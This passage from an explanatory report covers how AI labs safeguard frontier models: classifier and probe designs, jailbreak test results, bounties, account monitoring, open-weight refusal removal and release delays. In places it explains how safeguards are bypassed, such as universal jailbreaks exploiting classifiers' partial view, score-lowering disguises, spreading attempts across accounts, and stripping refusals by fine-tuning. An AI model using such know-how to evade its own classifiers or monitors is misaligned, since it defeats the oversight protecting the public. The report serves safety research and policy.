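| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
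| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The second category is the hardest to enforce, because the same request can come from an attacker or from a security firm the target has hired, and the text alone often doesn't show which. The line between the second and third categories also moves, because whether Fable 5 should help find a particular flaw depends on whether other models can find it. Anthropic therefore has to revise the list as competitors' models improve.

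According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has classifiers not only for cybersecurity but also for biology and chemistry, work on building advanced AI models, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model).

### Making classifiers cheaper and harder to fool

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier on the input and another on the output to guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that this system added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of requests in ordinary use. They also had people attack a version of the system again, and the attackers found four universal jailbreaks, spending an average of 27 hours on each. The jailbreaks exploited the fact that neither classifier saw the whole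 conversation.

The researchers then tried an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the request. This roughly halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but it raised the cost of running the safeguards by 50% because a larger classifier had to read every answer.

To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper classifier in front. It reads everything and passes suspicious conversations to the better one. The first classifier can afford to be jumpy, because a conversation it flags gets a second look instead of a refusal. In this design it flagged about 10% of traffic and cost about a third as much to run as the second. If the second costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

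1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

This takes less than half the compute of running the better classifier on everything. The first check uses about 77% of that compute, so the obvious way to save more was to make that check use less.

The final design replaces the first classifier with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's activations. The model has to compute these anyway in order to write its answer. At each token *t*, the probe calculates a score

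*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations at that point, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned from examples. A high score means that the conversation looks harmful. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of activations, much like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found. As an illustration of the cost, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on one of Google's open-weight models would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

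Training the probe was harder than it looks from the formula, because each example has one label for the whole conversation, while the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. A dangerous answer and a harmless one may begin with the same paragraph. Standard training would push the probe towards giving that harmless paragraph a 50% chance of being dangerous. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

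In the finished system the probe watches every answer and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that reads the text. The decision then depends on a weighted average of the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's works better than using either alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes. Two text classifiers tended to miss the same things. This fits the evidence that a jailbroken model can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. A disguise that fools a text classifier may leave that internal representation intact.

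The next table compares the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. A universal jailbreak got such answers to all eight.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Requests refused in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
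| 2025 design, retested | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The lower running cost is the most certain result. If the retested 2025 design also added 23% to the cost of running the model, the final one adds less than 1%. The final design's refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which it ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic. Anthropic compares this with the 2025 design's 0.38%, but the retested version of that design had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the new designs.

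The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the two classifiers in sequence, the same number of attempts would produce one or none nearly half the time. The final system is probably harder to jailbreak than the 2025 design, but these figures can't show that it is harder than the versions in between.

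### When do extra layers help?

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. With GPT-5.6, it kept the two-step monitor from GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol and another of the new models, it added activation classifiers, which do the same job as Anthropic's probe. If the activations suggest the model is about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while it runs a separate check on the text. The answer then either resumes or stops for good.

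OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitors on a deliberately difficult set of risky conversations.

| | Caught from the request | Caught from the answer | Caught overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall figures presumably include every conversation the monitor catches by checking either the request or the answer. They are lower than they would be if the two checks failed independently, which would catch 98.7% of the biology conversations and 94.9% of the cyber ones. In cybersecurity, checking the request as well as the answer raises the share caught only from 79.8% to 80.6%, because most of the conversations missed by one check are also missed by the other.

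Security engineers call the use of several imperfect safeguards "defence in depth". Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are unrelated, but 10% if the same attacks get past both. OpenAI therefore trains its models' refusals in biology separately from the classifiers, hoping the two will have different weaknesses. Unless someone has tested the layers together, multiplying their failure rates is likely to greatly underestimate how many attacks get through.

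### The safety margin

A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the classifier intervenes. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than for any earlier release.

An invented example shows the tradeoff. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, attacks average 4, and each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In one day, the service gets 100,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks. The last column shows what happens if attackers find a disguise that lowers every attack's score by one point.

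| Block everything above | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks missed with the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 135 | 16 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,275 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 15,866 | 0.1 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 stops about 14 more attacks and blocks about 2,100 more harmless requests, or roughly 160 for each attack stopped. Lowering it again, from 2 to 1, stops only two more attacks and blocks more than 6,000 more harmless requests for each one. If attackers use the disguise, however, that second step stops about 14 more attacks and blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests for each. A safety margin is therefore most useful against attacks that the developer hasn't seen yet. Real scores won't follow exact bell curves, and attackers will look for better disguises, so no margin is wide enough to stop every attack.

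The margin also affects how useful a jailbreak is. Many narrow jailbreaks only get a user into the margin, where most requests are harmless. Anthropic calls these jailbreaks minor. But a wide margin leads to more of them, because every harmless request that the classifier blocks gives someone a reason to look for a way around it.

Anthropic made false positives less annoying by passing blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of refusing them. Early data showed that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions needed this. That upper bound is far above the 0.05% of requests in the December trial, but one figure counts sessions and the other counts requests, and Fable 5's classifiers cover many more topics, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said it had chosen to release the model early rather than wait for precise safeguards, and that it hoped to narrow the safeguards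 later. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

### Searching for holes

Once a lab has built safeguards, it tries to break them. Much of this work is now automated. OpenAI used about 700,000 hours of computing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is roughly 1,000 GPUs running for a month. The search combined several methods, including reinforcement learning and techniques that improve an attack step by step. The fixes that followed stopped the best jailbreak the search had found, but the UK AI Security Institute still found others.

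For Astra, OpenAI first replayed the jailbreaks it already knew, to check that none had started working again. It then tried systematic variations on them, and finally searched for new ones. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. The search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. It estimates that one part of this effort took 200,000 GPU-hours. That figure counts only computing by the model under attack, not by the models attacking it, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI searched less than it had for GPT-5.6.

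Like the UK AI Security Institute's testers, the internal attackers had help that outsiders lack. They could read the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply, which helps a developer find weaknesses before outsiders do.

Next, outside firms test the model. Four firms started on GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, before its July 9 release. OpenAI changed its safeguards as their reports came in, and says it dealt with all of their findings before launch. Four private firms also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help an attack unlocks and how well the model still works afterwards. The same firms often test several releases, so they don't have to learn the company's rules and defences from scratch each time. Some outside testing isn't tied to a launch. The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's biological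 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI said that September that the work was meant to continue from one product to the next.

### Paying the public to look

Bounty programmes bring in many more attackers. Anthropic's programmes were invitation-only at first. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of a system Anthropic had not yet released. The company now keeps a programme open on HackerOne, a site where companies pay people to find security flaws. According to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, it occasionally includes special rounds for classifiers the company hopes to launch.

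Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 over an estimated 1,000 hours. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that they found no universal jailbreak and two that worked for specific, simpler tasks. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, none of them a successful jailbreak. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get ransomware out of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards attached, and failed. Other outside testers found a handful of jailbreaks, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal one in a brief first test.

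A thousand hours of testing without a universal jailbreak is good evidence, but it has limits. If people found such jailbreaks at a steady rate, the average time to find one would be at least 330 hours, with 95% confidence. But hours from different people aren't equivalent to the same number of hours from one person. The one serious jailbreak of Anthropic's December system took 30 hours. A hundred people who each gave up after ten hours would also log 1,000 hours, though none of them would have worked for 30.

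In Anthropic's own research, one bounty gave too favourable a result. Participants made 569,000 attempts against the system with two classifiers in sequence and found no universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the programme later found some, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in February 2026 that automated attacks had also produced universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

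### Watching and patching after release

Labs expect some jailbreaks to survive these measures. Anthropic says it aims to make these take so much time and effort to find that it can notice the attacker before anyone uses them widely. In the bounty on the December system, attackers made about 114 attempts an hour. At that pace, the 30-hour jailbreak would have taken about 3,400 attempts. An outsider who sent that many suspicious requests from one account would be easy to spot, though a careful attacker would spread them over many accounts.

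Both companies therefore look for patterns across conversations as well as judging each one. At OpenAI, an account that sets off the monitors often enough gets a more thorough automated review and sometimes a human one. The company may then switch the account to stricter safeguards, cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber help, or ban it. It can also invite a user with legitimate work to apply for a trusted-access programme, which gives vetted researchers more help than the public.

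To find such patterns, a company needs records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it needed the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Many businesses want their supplier to keep nothing, so Anthropic introduced new safeguards for them when Fable 5.1 came out around the start of September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that these could protect customers' data as well as keeping no records would, while still letting it police misuse.

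When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer reproduces it, then changes the safeguards and tests them again. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for this, and in June Anthropic said it was setting one up to watch the main channels for reports. Classifiers make the work faster, because a company can retrain a small classifier without changing the model it protects. Anthropic did this for Fable 5 in under three weeks in June 2026. Classifiers that read activations are harder to reuse for other models, because each model has its own patterns of activity. OpenAI therefore has to train and tune a new set for every model it releases.

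## Why is releasing downloadable weights a special case?

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and it removes every safeguard that depends on the developer running the model. The only safeguard left in each copy is the model's training to refuse certain requests, which anyone with a copy can remove.

### How cheaply can people remove the refusals?

The kind of training that teaches a model to refuse can also teach it to stop refusing, and people can also remove refusals by editing the weights directly. This used to take time and deep expertise. New tools now do it automatically, sometimes in a few minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a story by the US broadcaster NPR. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a $400 laptop was enough.

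Most people who want a model without refusals can download one that someone else has already altered. By May 2026, Hugging Face, a website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular editing method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Large models cost more to alter. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the price at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. That is still very little for a criminal group, and many attackers wouldn't need to spend it. In tests at Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the UK AI Security Institute had a similar experience with other Chinese models.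 Its testers report in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards hardly got in their way. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, they asked again.

An attacker who runs a private copy also avoids being watched. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers avoided using the best closed models because the companies' records could expose their methods and targets. He considers GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, the first open model good enough at long tasks for hackers to use without that worry. His argument is plausible but hard to test, because it concerns attacks that people decided not to attempt.

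The same privacy makes it hard to know how much harm open models do. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) reports that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the big platforms' controls, hundreds of them with guardrails removed. NPR's examples are anecdotes, such as a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The evidence is firmer for sexual images of children. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk by MIT researcher Casper (2025), says offenders prefer open models because they work offline, where there is little moderation.

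### OpenAI's delay in 2025

The clearest case of a company delaying a release for safety tests is GPT-OSS, which OpenAI had planned to release in early summer 2025. On June 10, Altman announced that it would come later in the summer because the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI is delaying its next model*. He didn't say what this was or mention safety.

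The second delay was about safety. On July 11, with the launch due the following week, Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time for "additional safety tests" and a review of "high-risk areas". He could not say how long this would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he added, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer*. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, also said the model "can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

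OpenAI released the model in two sizes on August 5, about three weeks later than it had planned in July. The company had commercial reasons not to wait much longer. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the launch as a way for OpenAI to get off the "wrong side of history" on openness while keeping its most valuable technology secret.

### What did OpenAI test?

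Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can alter. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make the larger GPT-OSS model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not build such a model from scratch.

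The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. A determined attacker could therefore have used a little extra training to get anything that the jailbreak Pliny posted on release day provided.

The researchers then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, to see whether either would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

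OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High, by one point on one test and did worse on the others. The altered model also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than R1, an open model from DeepSeek.

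The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks. The researchers blamed general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, which training on hacking puzzles didn't fix.

The margin in biology was not large, because in July OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High. The researchers also asked how much GPT-OSS would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released version. These models had not been maliciously fine-tuned, so the comparison probably understated how dangerous they could become and made the fully altered GPT-OSS look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI concluded that the release would advance the biological abilities of open models only slightly, if at all.

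### What did the outside reviewers change?

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. For example, OpenAI trained the biology version further on fixing laboratory procedures, and added a test of that skill with questions that could not have been in its training data.

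One of the three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected deserved more attention. The reviewers wanted to know how much an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that it would learn little from the comparison because closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions used in most of its tests. That is a fair point about the tests, but a real attacker can use a more capable closed model for the innocent-looking parts of a project and an open one for the rest.

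The reviewers checked how OpenAI measured the risk, but OpenAI alone decided whether it was acceptable. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this lack of outside oversight and the approach's reliance on a "moving target". The models OpenAI used for comparison changed during the tests. It first compared GPT-OSS mainly with DeepSeek's R1. Then two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that GPT-OSS would add little. Waiting can therefore make a release easier to justify even if the model stays the same.

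Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can add up. To use invented numbers, if every developer may release a model that scores up to three points above the best open one on a test of dangerous biology, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. The researchers therefore advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

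It is unclear which tests the developer ran in the extra weeks, or whether the model changed during that time. But a developer that cannot patch or recall a model has to do this testing before release. According to Transformer, its competitors DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

### Can a safeguard survive alteration?

Researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily undo their safeguards, with poor results. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews such methods and reports that they were consistently undone by a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. These methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it, so an attacker only has to restore access.

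O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of the model by removing relevant documents before training. A program searched the training text for terms associated with the subject. About 92% of the general training documents contained fewer than two such terms and were kept. The strictest version of the filter removed the rest. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

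The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training. An attacker would have to collect that text and teach the model the subject, which takes much more work than removing a habit of refusing.

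The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Another technique, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some protection against this. But every defence the researchers tried failed against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents. The researchers tested only small models without chat training, and used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

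OpenAI had less success with a gentler approach. For GPT-OSS, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. It then trained both GPT-OSS and o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction, to stop refusing, and the two performed about equally well on biology. Halving the text is much less effective than removing nearly all of it, because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain.

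Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking. Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow body of knowledge, but finding and exploiting software flaws draws on ordinary programming, which customers want a model to do well. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at coding and long tasks just by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and its hacking skill rose enough that the company wanted safety tests before publishing the weights.

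In 2026, developers still hadn't solved the problem of making protections survive changes to the model. In May, NPR described the work on filtering as early research. In July, AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Why publish the weights at all?

A user with a copy of the weights can adapt the model to an unusual task and run it without any company being able to read their data, raise the price, or change or withdraw the model. NTIA, a US government agency, argued in 2024 that open weights also weaken the market power of a few large developers and let less wealthy groups take part in AI research. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for openness, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

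Open models are also often cheaper to run, which helps attackers as well as everyone else. One of AISI's long simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 to run on Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safety researchers benefit in particular, because they needed access to the weights for the experiments that located refusal inside a model and showed how much depends on the first few words of a response. Even models without refusals have legitimate uses. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate terrorist plots. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools for removing refusals, told NPR that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

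The dispute over open models is partly commercial. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models, while Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, favours more caution. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models themselves, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position. It supports openness where developers and governments can manage the risks, and recommends public investment alongside it in monitoring and responding to misuse. This approach suits a model whose worst uses are mild or easy to counter, but it is much less reassuring for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because a better response cannot remove the copies attackers already have.

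### Does one lab's caution still matter?

On June 13, 2026, while Anthropic was still restricting Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a free download. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding software flaws. If so, Anthropic's caution might seem to have done little except keep the tool from honest users. This objection has grown stronger as Chinese companies have embraced open weights. Researchers say that shift is narrowing China's gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, updated in October 2026.

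Broader tests showed a larger gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with closed models on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The table gives the estimated gaps. Those for CAISI and Anthropic are calculated from the models' release dates.

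| Tester | Open model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | – | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks, Opus 4.5 on long attacks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | – | 6–7 months |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, on two tests | About 4 months |

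Anthropic's comparison is the most alarming. It is also the narrowest, because both tests measure only whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In one test, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In the other, GLM-5.3 completed 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview completed 6%.

These gaps limit what a lab can achieve by keeping its weights private. Doing so does little to stop attackers if people can already download a model that is just as good. If the lab's model is better than any downloadable one, defenders get roughly four to seven months before attackers have something similar without safeguards. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview during part of that time to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The head start helps only if people also fix the flaws, and AISI's figures suggest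 that the head start is shrinking.

On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but a month is short, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

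Chinese labs can be cautious too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights by the end of the month.

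## When have labs held a model back until its safeguards were ready?

In spring 2026, Anthropic kept its most capable class of model from the public for nine weeks while it built safeguards that were hard to bypass. This is the best example of a lab delaying a release because it expected jailbreaks. In the other well-known cases, the lab either had other concerns as well or had its safeguards ready in time and announced no delay.

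### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It said people might use the largest to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others online. It published a larger version in May, another in August and the largest in November. Meanwhile, universities studied how people might misuse the model, and OpenAI built a program that recognised about 95% of the largest version's output. In August, two graduate students published their own copy of the largest version, which people could download while OpenAI was still withholding the original.

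Jailbreaks played no part in the GPT-2 delay, because the model had no trained refusals to get around. OpenAI was worried about ordinary use of a model it could not recall, and had the same worry about GPT-OSS in 2025. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the concern reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what effect machine-written text would have. Some critics in 2019 suspected a publicity stunt, and sceptics made a similar accusation about Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

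OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and more reliable. More than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful output from the model, and OpenAI used what they found to train it further. In OpenAI's tests, the released version was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content.

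Jailbreaks were one of several concerns, including false statements and bias. OpenAI released GPT-4 without eliminating jailbreaks, as it acknowledged at launch, and Wei and colleagues soon found one for every harmful request in their main test. The public also had some access to GPT-4 during those months, because Microsoft had been running a version of it in its Bing search engine since February. OpenAI has reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

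### When do the labs' own rules require a delay?

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, OpenAI tests its leading models for abilities that could lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that also judged GPT-OSS, reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. The group then advises OpenAI's leaders on whether the model is safe enough to release.

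A jailbreak can cause a delay under this rule. If a model is past the threshold and an easy jailbreak unlocks its dangerous abilities, its safeguards are inadequate, so OpenAI has to improve them or restrict access. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called OpenAI's proposed safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion over how hard a jailbreak has to be before the safeguards count as adequate. For example, it released GPT-5.5 although the UK AI Security Institute had not been able to check the final fixes for a universal cyber jailbreak.

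Anthropic used to have a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk acceptably low. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction needed protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For a general release, the safeguards had to withstand intensive red-teaming, but for sufficiently trusted users Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. Jailbreaks were central to the rule because Anthropic thought large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

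Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic launched with the ASL-3 protections. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. It announced no delay. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), it had published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before the launch. The plans included classifiers, access tiers and a procedure for quickly patching new jailbreaks. A lab that starts this early can satisfy such a rule without a visible delay. OpenAI also prepared in advance when it expected its models to reach High in biology, and published its plans in June 2025, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

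Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8 and keeps the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones. For more advanced dangers, it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

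Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are as good as theirs. Both promises cover only models that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to pause. The policy has no danger threshold for cyberattacks, which were the main reason Anthropic gave for withholding a model that April.

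### Why did Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview?

Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. They found that it could discover and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw.

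On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

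Anthropic said it gave the model to its partners because it expected other developers to build models with similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before then. It said it withheld the model from everyone else because it lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous output.

No formal rule required this. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In a discussion of the footnote under *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one interpretation was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release. One commenter replied that Anthropic might have meant only that this was a specific danger the policy wasn't written for. That reading fits the policy's lack of a cyber threshold. But the critics' concern is also reasonable,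 because a company can reverse a voluntary decision more easily than one its policy requires.

Anthropic planned to try its new safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. It seems to have done so, because Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, but outside testers later compared Fable 5's cyber safeguards with those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, though it doesn't say how many it started with. On June 2, it invited about 150 more organisations into Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

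### The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

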